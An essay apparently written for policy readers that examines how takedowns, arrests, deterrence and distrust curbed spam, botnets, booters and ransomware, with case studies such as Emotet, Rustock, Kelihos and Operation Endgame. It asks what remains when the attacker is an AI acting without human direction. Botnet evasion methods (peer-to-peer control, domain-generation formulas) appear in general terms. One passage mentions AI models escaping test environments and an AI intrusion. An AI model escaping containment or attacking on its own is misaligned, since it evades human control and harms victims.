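# How arrests, attribution and deterrence helped defenders against spam, botnets and ransomware, and what is left of that record for an AI attacker

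## Security arms races and the part law enforcement plays in them

Crime against computer systems is an arms race. Attackers find a method that pays, defenders learn to block it, and attackers change the method. Over the past two decades, criminals have sent billions of spam messages, built botnets (networks of secretly hijacked computers under one controller), and spread ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. These crimes persist, but they have not made the internet unusable. Engineers did much of the work of containing them with filters, software updates and backups. Police and prosecutors also seized servers, arrested or publicly named suspects, and threatened punishment.

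Some writers on artificial intelligence argue from this history that defenders with AI may also cope with AI attackers, since attackers and defenders have adapted to each other for decades and defenders have mostly coped. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) give a careful version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They observe that harm depends on context, which an AI model often lacks. A persuasive email could serve marketing or phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords, and the model that writes it lacks the information to distinguish them. They conclude that the main protection cannot be training models to refuse bad requests. It has to come later in the attack, from mail filters, browser warnings, operating systems that block intruders and employees who know what to look for. These defences, they write, "evolved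 over decades to become effective against human attackers", and defenders should now strengthen them against attackers who use AI. Defenders can also use AI themselves. Google, for instance, has added language models to its fuzzing tools, which feed programs unusual inputs to expose their flaws.

Narayanan and Kapoor then extend the argument from misuse to misalignment, which they define as an AI system acting against the intent of its developer or user. In this case, they note, no user has bad intentions. They regard catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative risk they discuss, and they expect people to keep control of important decisions. But they hold that defences against misuse will also protect against misaligned systems.

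Kapoor and Narayanan returned to this history in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They credit the defeat of early internet worms to rewards for people who report flaws, better browsers and operating systems, automated testing and faster patching, and do not list arrests among the causes. They admit that the transition was painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also think AI may upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, with schools, hospitals and power grids most exposed.

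Security specialists disagree about whether AI will favour attackers. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), on the blog Schneier on Security, argues that attackers have long had the advantage and that AI could tip the balance completely. Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, expects AI to favour defenders, on the grounds that it is good at detection and poor at deception. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that AI-assisted defence may never reach organisations with old software and few security staff. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, reviewed dozens of arguments about attack, defence and the character of cyber conflict and concluded that there is no single answer.

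How well defenders have coped is debatable. A research team led from Cambridge measured the cost of cybercrime in 2012 and again in 2019. Over that period, payment fraud doubled but fell slightly as a share of all payments, according to the team's summary, *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper. The abstract in Schneier on Security's *The Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) puts the yearly loss from purely computer-based crimes at tens of cents per citizen, and the cost of defending against the platforms behind them and behind payment fraud at tens of dollars. The team also concluded that most cybercriminals "operate with impunity". If so, punishment can explain little of the defenders' success. Yet Ross Anderson, one of the researchers, told the University of Cambridge that a small number of gangs lay behind many incidents and that locking them up would do far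 more than selling the public antivirus software. If the damage is that concentrated, a few arrests could prevent much of it.

### How spam, botnets, booters and ransomware make money

Spam is advertising at other people's expense. A merchant, often selling counterfeit medicine or pirated software, pays a mailer a commission on each sale and needs a bank or payment company to accept the buyer's card. Very few recipients buy anything, so the mailer must send enormous numbers of messages at almost no cost. In 2010 one botnet sent about a third of all spam and earned its owners roughly $2.7 million. Keeping spam out probably cost the world more than a billion dollars.

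Botnets make it cheap to send spam. An author writes the malicious program, and an operator gets it onto computers and sends them orders from a command-and-control server. Operators can also pay specialists to infect computers for them. Around 2010, specialists charged about $130 per thousand computers in the United States and as little as $3 per thousand in China. The operator then uses the network or rents it out for spam, fake clicks on advertisements, stealing bank passwords or denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic.

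A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) describes subscriptions that start at a few dollars and reach about $20 a month for unlimited use. In a common type of attack, the booter sends small requests to badly configured machines around the internet and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the machines send much larger replies to the victim. An attack usually lasts five to ten minutes. Customers include teenagers who want to stop an online exam and gamers who want an opponent offline, and many of them wrongly believe this is legal. Many operators began as customers. Most earn very little, though some large booters have made thousands of dollars a month.

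Ransomware needs the longest chain of people, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and National Crime Agency (NCA) described in *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* (2023). Thieves harvest passwords and sell them in bulk, typically for under $100. An access broker tests which passwords open a company's network, looks up what the company is worth and resells the good ones for thousands of dollars. The buyer is usually an affiliate, a partner who carries out attacks with a ransomware group's software. The affiliate moves through the network, copies the data and locks the files.

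A ransomware group supplies its partners, called affiliates, with the software, a channel for negotiating with victims and a leak page that lists victims and publishes their stolen data. In return it takes a share of the ransom, which was about 45 per cent until competition between groups pushed it down. This arrangement is called ransomware-as-a-service. A money launderer then splits the cryptocurrency payment into small amounts, passes them through several exchanges and converts them into spendable money. The group may know little about what its affiliates do. LockBit, for example, denied attacking Royal Mail until it worked out which affiliate was responsible.

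*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes the hackers of the 1980s as a few skilled people who built their own tools. Later, toolmakers found that their customers struggled to use the tools, and that they made more money by selling the whole service. The work then split into specialities, some of which need almost no technical skill, so each criminal now needs to know less than before but has to rely on more strangers.

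### Four ways to reduce attacks

Technical defence changes the target and doesn't depend on who is attacking. A filter discards spam, a patch closes a hole in software, and a backup lets a hospital restore its files without paying. The NCSC and NCA judge that most ransomware incidents start from poor upkeep, such as missing patches or weak passwords, and that fixing these problems would interrupt most attacks. But people are slow to fix them. Criminals usually have a working attack within a week of a patch's release, while in June 2023 about a tenth of Microsoft Exchange mail servers still lacked a patch released in February.

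Law enforcement can act against attackers by removing machines or people, changing what attackers expect, or breaking the trust between criminals. All of these require some attribution, which means tracing an attack to a machine, an online identity, a person or a sponsor, but how much they require varies a good deal.

In a takedown, police or companies seize or disable an attacker's servers, domains or software, as police did with the Emotet botnet in 2021. This requires the least knowledge of the attacker, because investigators have to identify the right machine or domain name but not who runs it, or whether anyone does. They may also redirect infected computers to a sinkhole, a server that defenders run, so that the computers no longer reach the attacker. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 booter domains, and Vu and colleagues recount that American hosting and domain companies helped send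 visitors to a police page instead.

Imprisoning offenders stops them from committing further offences, an effect criminologists call incapacitation. Police first need a legal name, a place and evidence that will stand up in court, and the division of labour among offenders makes all three harder to get. According to the NCSC and NCA, it is often impossible to attribute a ransomware incident to a single actor. British law also treats writing and selling the software as a different offence from carrying out the attack, so investigators have to establish who did which part. Even a fully identified suspect may never face trial if they live in a safe haven, a country that will neither prosecute nor extradite them.

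Deterrence prevents offences by making people expect punishment, and it can reach people whom the police never arrest. Lohn argues that the risk of arrest or retaliation holds attackers back to some degree, and that even criminals under a foreign government's protection probably sense that its patience has limits. Consistent with this, many ransomware groups forbid affiliates to attack hospitals or critical infrastructure, though they enforce these rules unevenly, which NCSC and NCA interpret as a calculation about police attention. As counterexamples, Lohn notes that the WannaCry and NotPetya worms spread indiscriminately and that criminals have hit hospitals and a major American fuel pipeline. Attribution makes deterrence more credible, since a threat of punishment means little to someone who feels untraceable. A general belief that police can identify offenders may be enough to deter someone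 they have not yet identified.

Trust matters because criminals cannot take each other to court. A buyer of stolen card numbers cannot check whether the seller has sold the same numbers to ten other people, so buyers depend on reputation. *How to Disrupt a Market* (Gallo, Heath and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment, with 392 participants, on how to damage such a market. Groups of three sellers and four buyers traded for 20 rounds, and sellers could lie about what they were offering. In one version, the researchers gave each purchase a 20 per cent chance of vanishing and did not tell the buyer why. Market efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that participants achieved, fell by 70 per cent, and sellers' earnings fell by 63 per cent. In another version, the researchers replaced a fifth of the buyers' ratings with random ones. This had no effect on efficiency, perhaps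 because buyers relied on their own dealings with a seller. The participants were paid volunteers, so the percentages are a poor guide to real criminal markets. The mechanism is still plausible, and it requires attribution only to an online identity, because police can ruin a nickname's reputation without learning who uses it.

Unlike removing an attacker's machines, arrest, deterrence and distrust all depend on the attacker being human. Prison works because a person has one body and cannot carry on the business elsewhere through a copy. A threat works on someone who can foresee punishment and wants to avoid it. Distrust does damage when people need partners and fear that those partners will cheat them or talk to the police.

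### AI as a tool and AI as the attacker

When a criminal uses an AI tool, there is still a person to catch. Hughes and colleagues drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels and found little disruption from AI by early 2026. Skilled offenders used chatbots much as they had used reference sheets for code. Beginners mostly preferred ready-made scripts. The clearest changes came in trades already heavily automated, such as social media bots and the manipulation of search results.

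AI tools have improved quickly since then, and the same researchers sketch a more disruptive future in which one person buys software that does the work of a whole criminal gang. Police would then lose the help they get when partners quarrel or inform on each other, but whoever collected the money could still go to prison. Lohn expects fewer clues from human operators as AI does more of the work, but notes that servers, motives and intercepted messages would still give investigators leads.

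An AI attacker with no person behind it is an AI system carrying out an attack that no human ordered. People built the system and own the computers it runs on, but none of them chose the victim or expects a share of the ransom. In March 2026, scenarios of AI systems breaking loose seemed like science fiction to Hughes and colleagues, although they noted that a few unreleased models had escaped their test environments. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, made that view harder to hold.

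A mail filter can stop a phishing message whether a person or a machine decided to send it, and to that extent Narayanan and Kapoor are right to extend the lesson from misuse to misalignment. But the defences they praise developed while attackers could also go to prison, feared prison and had to trust one another. The precedent applies almost in full to an AI attacker if those pressures did little, but if they did a lot, defenders would be relying on a record achieved partly by means they no longer have. We therefore need to know which part of that record depends on the attacker being a person.

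## Taking down the servers behind botnets and attack services

Defenders can take down servers without identifying who runs them. So if takedowns explain much of the defenders' success, much of that success should carry over to an AI attacker with no person behind it. Spam and denial-of-service attacks have fallen sharply after some takedowns, but most of these drops lasted only weeks or months, and operators who were not arrested could usually start again.

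### How a takedown works

Infected computers have to contact another machine to get instructions, so investigators run the malware (malicious software) on a computer of their own and note which addresses it contacts. They then seek access to the servers at those addresses, which often lead to further servers. This can be slow. Police spent nearly two years mapping the servers of Emotet, a botnet whose operators sold other criminals access to hijacked computers, according to the National Crime Agency's *NCA in international takedown of notorious malware Emotet* (2021). The agency also tracked the group's money and found that it had spent almost $500,000 on its infrastructure in two years. Payment and registration records helped investigators trace criminals who used Emotet.

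Investigators then need legal authority, usually in several countries at once, because hosting companies own the servers and registration companies control the domain names. A court can order the seizure of a server or a domain without knowing who uses it. Companies can also go to court, and American courts let them sue defendants not yet identified as "John Does". In October 2020, Microsoft used trademark law against Trickbot, a botnet that worked closely with Emotet.

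The seizures have to happen together, because the operators can use a single surviving control server to send every infected computer a new list of addresses. James Shank, whose company Team Cymru helped with the Emotet operation, told the journalist Aaron Schaffer that the number of control servers had to go from about a hundred to zero and stay there.

Infected computers keep contacting the old addresses after a seizure, so defenders redirect the traffic to a server they control, called a sinkhole, which also gives them a list of victims to warn. But the malware is still on the computers, and owners are slow to remove it. Vu and colleagues note that many routers were still compromised two years after the VPNFilter botnet was disrupted, and that millions of machines still carried the Conficker worm years after defenders had sinkholed it. If defenders lose control of the sinkhole's addresses,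 somebody else can take over the computers.

Police therefore sometimes remove the malware themselves. In 2023 the FBI got into the servers of Qakbot, a botnet that several ransomware groups had used to enter their victims' networks, and identified more than 700,000 infected computers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, the FBI then routed the botnet's traffic through its own servers, which sent the infected computers a command to download an uninstaller. Authorities also seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency, but the announcement mentions no arrests. The uninstaller removed only Qakbot, so any other malware installed through it remained on the computers.

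Botnet operators can make takedowns harder in several ways. The simplest is to keep spare servers in different countries, so police try to map the whole network before acting against any of it.

Operators can also use peer-to-peer control, in which each infected computer keeps a list of neighbours and exchanges orders with them, so there is no central server to seize. If the operators sign their orders cryptographically, the computers ignore orders from anyone else. Defenders respond by joining the network with machines that pose as infected computers. These machines hand out false lists of neighbours until the infected computers' lists contain only the defenders' machines, which then act as a sinkhole.

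Operators can also give the malware a formula that turns each day's date into a new list of domain names, sometimes thousands of them. Infected computers try each name in turn, so the operators, who can generate the same list, need to register only one name to regain control. Defenders can extract the formula from a copy of the malware, work out the upcoming names and register or block them first. But they have to do this for every name, every day, which becomes expensive.

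### Emotet

Emotet first appeared in 2014 as a program for stealing bank passwords. It spread through emails with infected Word documents disguised as invoices, delivery notices or news about COVID-19. Its operators later found a better business in installing other criminals' malware, including Trickbot and the Ryuk ransomware, on the computers they had hijacked. Schaffer cites an estimate from the security company Proofpoint that Emotet was involved in roughly 30 per cent of all malicious emails by the end of 2019.

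On 26 January 2021, police forces from several countries took control of Emotet's servers. Counts of these servers differ because they include different kinds. Eurojust and Europol's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) refers to several hundred, which managed infected machines, spread the malware or served other criminal groups. The National Crime Agency says at least 700 were taken down. There were far fewer command servers. A Swiss specialist told the security news site Krebs on Security (2021) that about 98 were active just before the operation, and Dutch police said that two of the three primary ones were in the Netherlands.

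Police disrupted Emotet through its own update system. Infected computers regularly fetched updates from the control servers, so police replaced the malware on those servers with their own file. Once the computers downloaded it, they reported to the police, and the operators could no longer reach them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* says investigators had found the addresses of about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected between April 2020 and mid-January 2021.

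Ukrainian police filmed a raid on a building in which they seized cash, computers and what looked like gold bars. Two Ukrainians were accused of keeping Emotet's infrastructure running. The Record's *Global Operation Takes Down Part of Emotet, ‘World’s Most Dangerous Malware’* reported that police had arrested both and that they faced up to 12 years in prison, but the police statement quoted by Krebs on Security says only that officers had identified them. The core of the group was widely thought to be in Russia, out of reach. One analyst told The Record that the arrests would make this operation more effective than the purely technical action against Trickbot. Another said the leaders had plenty of resources and would rebuild quickly.

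The file from the police also contained a timer that uninstalled Emotet at 1 p.m. on 25 April 2021, by each computer's own clock. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* put the number of computers at roughly one million. The operators had now lost their servers and, as far as anyone could tell, every computer they had hijacked.

Emotet returned in November. Trickbot had survived the action against it in 2020, and its operators began installing a new version of Emotet on computers they already controlled. Researchers quoted in The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) found that the new botnet was small and not yet sending spam. It grew again, sent spam in bursts through 2022 and early 2023, and then went quiet. By then, some of its operators had moved on to other botnets. When police acted against a further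 set of botnets in May 2024, Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, announced in *Major operation to take down dangerous malware systems* (2024) that Emotet's operators had created them.

Ten months was a long absence in this trade, probably largely because the mass uninstall left the operators with no machines of their own. But they still had their software and a partner with a working botnet.

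### Avalanche, McColo and Rustock

Avalanche was a hosting network that criminals rented to run malware, send phishing emails and recruit money launderers. It hid its servers behind a constantly changing set of hijacked computers, so blocking any single address achieved little. Police and prosecutors from about 30 countries acted against it on 30 November 2016, after an investigation of more than four years. Europol counted five arrests, 37 searches, 39 seized servers and another 221 that hosting companies took offline after police notified them. Authorities also seized, blocked or sinkholed more than 800,000 domains, many of which malware on the network was due to generate later. A Ukrainian court released the alleged organiser after his arrest, and police did not catch him again until February 2018.

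McColo was a hosting company in California whose customers included the operators of several of the largest spam botnets. In November 2008, the two companies that connected it to the internet cut it off after a Washington Post reporter sent them evidence. The police were not involved, and nobody was arrested at the time. Estimates of the immediate fall in the world's spam range from about half to three quarters.

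The McColo shutdown left the botnets intact, with hundreds of thousands of infected computers that could still take orders. One botnet, Srizbi, could generate new domain names. The security company FireEye worked out the formula and registered the names for about two weeks, but stopped because of the cost. The operators then registered the next names and regained control of their botnet. McColo also got back online for a few hours, which let the operators of another botnet, Rustock, point their machines to servers elsewhere. By March 2009, about four months after the shutdown, Google's mail-filtering service was measuring as much spam as before.

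Microsoft shut down the Rustock botnet in March 2011. It sued the unknown operators, obtained a court order and, with US marshals, removed hard drives from five hosting companies in seven cities on the same day. Authorities in the Netherlands and China helped cut off servers and domains that the operators could have used as backups. Global spam fell by about a third within days. Over the next three months, the number of internet addresses with a Rustock infection more than halved as owners cleaned their computers. Microsoft offered $250,000 for information about the operators. Nobody went to prison for running Rustock, but the botnet never came back.

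These cases don't show that arrests make a takedown last. Emotet returned after two reported arrests, while Rustock stayed down without any. How completely the defenders cut the operators off from their botnet seems to matter more. After the McColo shutdown, defenders lost control within days or weeks, whereas Microsoft and its partners had closed Rustock's backup routes in advance. Rustock may also have stayed down because its operators had less reason to rebuild after a major programme that paid spammers commissions on counterfeit medicine closed in autumn 2010. Four cases are too few to separate these explanations, and spam volumes vary for many other reasons.

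### The booter seizures of 2022 and 2023

The evidence on booters is better, because police have seized dozens at a time and researchers have counted attacks before and after. Vu and colleagues worked with the police on the seizures of December 2022 and May 2023. Every week before the first seizures, they checked which booters worked and ranked them by size. They also hosted the page that replaced the seized sites, so they could record visits.

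The study used four sources to measure attacks. Two were networks of honeypots, decoy machines that imitate the badly configured computers booters exploit. The third was alerts from customers of NETSCOUT, a network security company, and the fourth was the attack totals that booters publish to impress customers. The study then used a statistical model to compare the weekly counts with those expected from the season and the earlier trend.

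In the first wave, police seized 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Of these, 23 did not return and 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. Most of those that returned used nearly the same name with a different ending, such as .net instead of .com. In the second wave, police seized 11 booters, including nine they had already seized in December. All 11 returned, after a median of 42 hours. Operators had also become faster at setting up again. For the nine booters seized twice, the median time from registering a new domain to having a working site was an hour. Operators also relied less on American companies. The share of seized domains with an American registration fell from 88 per cent in the first wave to 69 per cent in the second, though the second figure covers only 13 domains.

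The sites returned more readily than their customers. Sites that replaced those taken down in the first wave drew 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than the originals. The second wave cut their traffic by a further 70 per cent, but this time traffic recovered in two weeks, which suggests the remaining customers were more committed.

Attacks fell too, though for a shorter time. After the first wave, one honeypot network recorded a drop from about 45,000 attacks a week to 25,000, and the other a drop from 80,000 to 40,000. NETSCOUT's count of the kind of attack most typical of booters fell from about 100,000 to 70,000. The booters' own figures fell proportionally less, from 55 million to 45 million. Vu and colleagues estimated that attacks fell by 20 to 40 per cent worldwide and found that the reduction lasted about six weeks at most, roughly as long as after a smaller operation in 2018. The second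 wave had no statistically significant effect in any of the four sources.

Even the first-wave figure is probably too high. Attacks often decline around Christmas, and two of the four sources showed a significant drop in December 2021, when there was no takedown. The paper therefore treats its estimate as an upper limit on the seizures' effect.

Visits stayed low while attacks recovered, so customers must have found other ways to attack. The two largest booters, which claimed more than half of all attacks, had survived both waves. They grew little after the first, and most of the recovery came from small new booters. A seizure removes a seller but not the demand, and a new seller needs little more than a website and rented attack capacity.

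Police also tried to scare off customers. Before the first wave, Britain's National Crime Agency had set up websites that looked like booters, expecting people to move to them when the real ones disappeared. People who registered saw a warning about the law, and officers visited a few of them. The agency revealed the scheme in March 2023 so that customers would wonder whether the next booter they tried was also a trap. The fake sites received 7,001 visits in about two months. On their busiest day, 30 December 2022, they drew about a third as many visits as the seized and replacement sites from the first wave combined, but interest faded after about a week.

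It is hard to say how much the fake sites added, because the study cannot separate the effect of the seizures from that of fear. On one large hacking forum, some users warned others to stay away from booters, and talk of being arrested was more common than five years earlier. Seven suspected operators had also been arrested around the time of the first wave, six in the United States and one in Britain.

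Fear seems to explain some of the closures. The day after the first seizures, someone wrote in a chat that the income was risky and predicted more police action. Two operators openly gave up, and over the following months operators offered a booter's source code for sale or asked for freelance programming work. Several other booters had already closed in the weeks before the first wave. Presumably, some operators of the 23 booters that stayed shut could have reopened within a day but chose not to.

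### Operation Endgame

Since 2024, police in Europe and North America have tried to make takedowns continuous. Operation Endgame targets the malware that gives criminals their first access to a computer, on the theory that many ransomware groups depend on a few suppliers. Its first action week, in May 2024, hit several botnets, including Trickbot and Bumblebee. One of the main suspects had earned at least €69 million by renting out infrastructure for ransomware, according to Eurojust.

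That operation also gave police a database of people who had paid for access to computers infected with Smokeloader, one of the botnets. Investigators used it to find customers, and a follow-up led to five detentions, according to Operation Endgame's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks*. Seized servers can therefore help police identify people they could not have named before.

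By May 2025 some of the same malware was back. The second action week targeted successors of the previous year's groups, and Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025) again lists Trickbot and Bumblebee. It also lists Qakbot, which the FBI had uninstalled from computers around the world less than two years earlier. Police identified 37 suspects and obtained warrants for 20 of them. TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs* noted that DanaBot, another target that week, had resurfaced by the third action week, in November 2025. The third week concentrated on other malware, including the password stealer Rhadamanthys, and led to the arrest of one main suspect, according to Eurojust's *Authorities continue to protect citizens from cybercriminals during major malware operation* (2025).

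In June 2026 police cleaned 14,971 websites that had been infecting their visitors through fake browser updates. They also took down servers behind StealC, another password stealer. Otto (2026), in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, reports that investigators dismantled 102 StealC servers in a second action in November. Police may have missed some of these servers in June, so the number doesn't measure how much the operators rebuilt. But StealC still had a large network five months after its first takedown.

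| Action | Main targets | Servers | Domains | Arrests reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, Pikabot, Smokeloader, Bumblebee, Trickbot | over 100 | over 2,000 | 4 | Eurojust |
| May 2025 | Bumblebee, Trickbot, Qakbot, DanaBot and others | over 300 | 650 | none (20 warrants) | Eurojust |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 | 20 | 1 | Eurojust |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 326 | 142 | none | Operation Endgame |
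| November 2026 | CastleRAT, Gootloader, StealC | 235 | 257 | none | Otto |

The five actions removed nearly 2,000 servers and led to five reported arrests, not counting the Smokeloader customers. These figures measure police activity and are little guide to how much crime the operation prevented. Estimating that would take a study of ransomware like the one Vu and colleagues did of booters, comparing infections or attacks with what would have happened otherwise. The repeat targets show that one takedown is often not enough. Repeated takedowns can still help, because operators who have to rebuild every year lose income and customers in the meantime.

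### What operators keep after a takedown

Investigators can carry out every technical step of a takedown without identifying a suspect. They can map servers, get a court order, seize machines and domains, redirect traffic and uninstall malware knowing only which machines send the commands. They need cooperation from whoever hosts those machines or registers the domains, so operators move to countries and companies that cooperate less.

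Seizing a botnet's servers does not take away its operators' ability to rebuild it. The source code may be on a laptop in another country, and the operators still know how to run a botnet and whom to sell to. After the Emotet arrests, Kimberly Goody of the security company FireEye told Schaffer that much would depend on how important the two suspects were and whether anyone else had the code. The Emotet group could also easily have paid for new servers, since it moved $10.5 million through a single cryptocurrency platform in two years, about twenty times what it spent on infrastructure.

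Takedowns have lasted longest where rebuilding was difficult or the operators lost interest. Removing malware from infected computers makes rebuilding harder for any operator, but losing interest depends on people who get tired or frightened, or who can earn a living some other way. The first wave of booter takedowns worked partly because some operators gave up. In the second wave, police mostly faced operators who had already chosen to come back once, so it is probably the better guide to an attacker that fear does not discourage.

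## Arresting the people who run the attacks

A takedown leaves the operator free to rebuild, so police also try to make arrests. Arrests of well-known spammers did little to reduce total spam, because other spammers carried on. Arrests seem to have done more damage to individual botnets and ransomware groups, especially when police seized their servers at the same time.

### How much crime an arrest prevents

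Incapacitation works even on people who don't fear prison, but it reduces crime only to the extent that nobody else takes over the work. An arrest prevents the attacks the person would have made, minus the attacks a replacement makes instead:

Attacks prevented = r × T − s × (T − d)

Here r is the number of attacks per month that the person carries out or makes possible, and T is the number of months the arrest keeps them from attacking. A replacement starts after d months and adds s attacks per month that would not otherwise have happened. If no replacement starts within T months, the second term is zero.

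Suppose police arrest the developer of a ransomware program that affiliates use in 20 attacks a month, and the developer spends 36 months in prison. The group needs a year to find another developer, whose less reliable program supports 15 attacks a month. The arrest prevents 20 × 36 − 15 × 24 = 360 attacks. Now suppose police instead arrest an affiliate who carries out two attacks a month, and the affiliate also spends 36 months in prison. If the group finds an equally good affiliate within a month, the arrest prevents 2 × 36 − 2 × 35 = 2 attacks.

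T can differ a lot from the length of the sentence. T is shorter if the offender would soon have quit anyway, and longer if they stay out of crime after release. A slow investigation also reduces T, because the offender spends more of their career free. The delay d depends partly on what the others still have, such as source code and customers. A program can be replaced even faster, since a second copy can start at once and works as well as the first. In that case d is zero and s equals r, so shutting down one copy prevents nothing.

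Police would therefore like to arrest the people who are hardest to replace, but Gallo and colleagues note that these people are often anonymous or out of reach abroad.

### Robert Soloway and Alan Ralsky

American authorities arrested Robert Soloway, a Seattle marketer whom investigators called the "Spam King", on 30 May 2007. The email security company IronPort's daily count of spam worldwide jumped from about 72 billion messages to about 81 billion the day before the arrest, then fell to 70 billion on the day itself, according to CRN's *Alleged Spam King Soloway Arrested*. IronPort's Rand Wacker warned against linking the drop to Soloway. In June, Nussey (2007) cited another IronPort count of 70 billion messages in 24 hours, the same as two weeks earlier. At MessageLabs, another company that filtered email, spam rose from about 44 per cent of the messages checked in May to almost 48 per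 cent in the first days of June, according to IT Jungle's *Spam Lives On Following Arrest of 'Spam King'* (2007).

Soloway was easy to replace. Wacker told CRN that Soloway was one of hundreds of spam ringleaders, most of them outside the United States, and that he had not built his own botnets. Soloway used a program called Dark Mailer to send messages through computers that other people had hijacked. Those people were still free and could rent the same computers to someone else.

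Alan Ralsky's gang used spam to promote cheap, rarely traded shares and profited by trading them as the price rose. The scheme ran from January 2004 to September 2005, and prosecutors charged him in December 2007. He pleaded guilty in June 2009 and received 51 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Detroit Spammer and Three Co-Conspirators Sentenced*.

Security experts disagreed about what the charges would achieve. In CRN's *Ralsky Indictment Won't Reduce Spam*, Paul Ferguson of Trend Micro said spam never decreased after a prominent indictment. Richard Stiennon of Fortinet thought spam did slow for a while, because a handful of people sent half of it at any one time. The figures from Soloway's arrest support Ferguson's view, though they cover only a few weeks.

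Stock spam, Ralsky's speciality, may have declined before prosecutors announced the charges. In 2007 the security company Marshal saw it drop from around 30 per cent of all spam to 5.1 per cent, according to eWeek's *Has Pump-and-Dump Spam Been Dumped?*. Researchers at a rival company, Sophos, doubted that there had been a decline. Marshal attributed part of the drop to the US financial regulator's decision to suspend trading in more than 30 of the companies that spammers were promoting, as Dark Reading's *Marshal announced pump 'n dump spam has dropped significantly* reported. If Marshal was right, regulators reduced stock spam by making it less profitable, without having to find the spammers. Cisco's *The Highs and Lows of the Pump and Dump Scam* notes that spammers still sent it after the members of Ralsky's gang went to prison.

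### Oleg Nikolaenko and Mega-D

Unlike Soloway, Oleg Nikolaenko was accused of running his own botnet, Mega-D. It consisted of about 500,000 computers, could send 10 billion messages a day and at times accounted for a third of the world's spam. American investigators had been tracking Nikolaenko, a 23-year-old from Moscow, since at least 2007. Russia does not extradite its citizens, so the FBI waited until he visited a car show in Las Vegas and arrested him there on 4 November 2010, according to Network Computing's *FBI Busts Alleged Mega D Botnet Mastermind*.

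A year earlier, the security company FireEye had taken down part of Mega-D without an arrest. Within 16 days, the botnet was sending more spam than before. It did not recover after the arrest. In February 2011, SecureWorks' *Spambot Evolution 2011* reported no new infections since Nikolaenko's arrest and called the botnet effectively dead, but warned that someone else might still have the source code.

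This is weaker evidence for arrests than it first appears, because Mega-D had already become much less active in the months before Nikolaenko's arrest (Martin, 2010, *Spam falls to 2008 levels*). The arrest may have stopped him from rebuilding the botnet again, or it may have removed the operator of a botnet that was failing anyway.

Joe Stewart, a SecureWorks researcher who had helped the FBI with the case, expected only a short dip in spam. He told Live Science (*Top Spam Kingpin Arrested*) that there were plenty of other botnet operators and that merchants were still looking for people to advertise their goods. He added that few spammers worked on Nikolaenko's scale.

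The world's spam fell much further than Stewart expected. Cisco estimated that it dropped from 300 billion messages a day in June 2010 to 40 billion in June 2011, according to Krebs on Security, which gave part of the credit to police and security researchers. Nikolaenko's arrest can explain little of this, because spam had already reached its lowest level since 2008 in the third quarter of 2010, before the FBI caught him. The Rustock takedown followed in March 2011. Martin also mentions that criminals may have been moving from spam to phishing and malware because these paid better.

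### Peter Levashov and Kelihos

Peter Levashov's is the most informative spam case, because defenders took over his botnets several times while he was free and once more when police arrested him. Prosecutors had charged him in December 2007, under his alias Peter Severa, as one of Ralsky's co-defendants. But he lived in Russia, which was a safe haven for him, and stayed free for more than nine years.

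He used the time to run one botnet after another. CyberScoop's *Pioneering spammer Peter Levashov is sentenced to time served after 33 months* reports that he admitted operating Storm Worm, Waledac and Kelihos. Storm Worm appeared in 2007, and Waledac replaced it. CrowdStrike, a security company that helped shut down Kelihos, writes in *Farewell to Kelihos and ZOMBIE SPIDER* that researchers took over Waledac in September 2010 and that the first version of Kelihos appeared three months later.

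Kelihos used peer-to-peer control, so defenders attacked it by feeding the infected computers false lists of neighbours, and succeeded four times. After each of the first three takeovers, Levashov bought access to newly infected computers and rebuilt the botnet from scratch. The malware's developer also learned from the attacks, and later versions had several layers of encryption and a list of suspicious addresses for infected computers to avoid. The last version appeared in summer 2013 and ran for almost four years.

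Levashov went to Spain in April 2017, and police arrested him in Barcelona. At about the same time, defenders took over the botnet in an operation that went further than the earlier ones. The Shadowserver Foundation's *Kelihos.E Botnet* (2017) describes how they gained control of the whole peer-to-peer network, seized or disrupted the servers behind it and used a court order to redirect its backup domains. In five days, almost 46,000 infected machines contacted the sinkholes while trying to reach the network.

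This time nobody rebuilt Kelihos, and it was still inactive when CrowdStrike published a history of the botnet more than a year later. The more thorough takedown may explain this, but I would not expect that alone to have stopped Levashov, who had already replaced an entire botnet three times. The source code probably survived his arrest, since CrowdStrike thinks somebody else wrote the malware, but Kelihos lost an operator who had the money, customers and patience to start again.

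His customers could switch to other spam services. One of his main competitors advertised in a criminal forum's thread about the arrest, three days after the thread began or perhaps three days after the arrest itself.

 

Some of them may have moved to the Necurs botnet, which sent two kinds of spam that Kelihos had also sent. Cisco Talos' *The Many Tentacles of Necurs Botnet* shows it promoting a stock on 12 April, and Flashpoint saw it begin sending spam for dating scams in mid-April.

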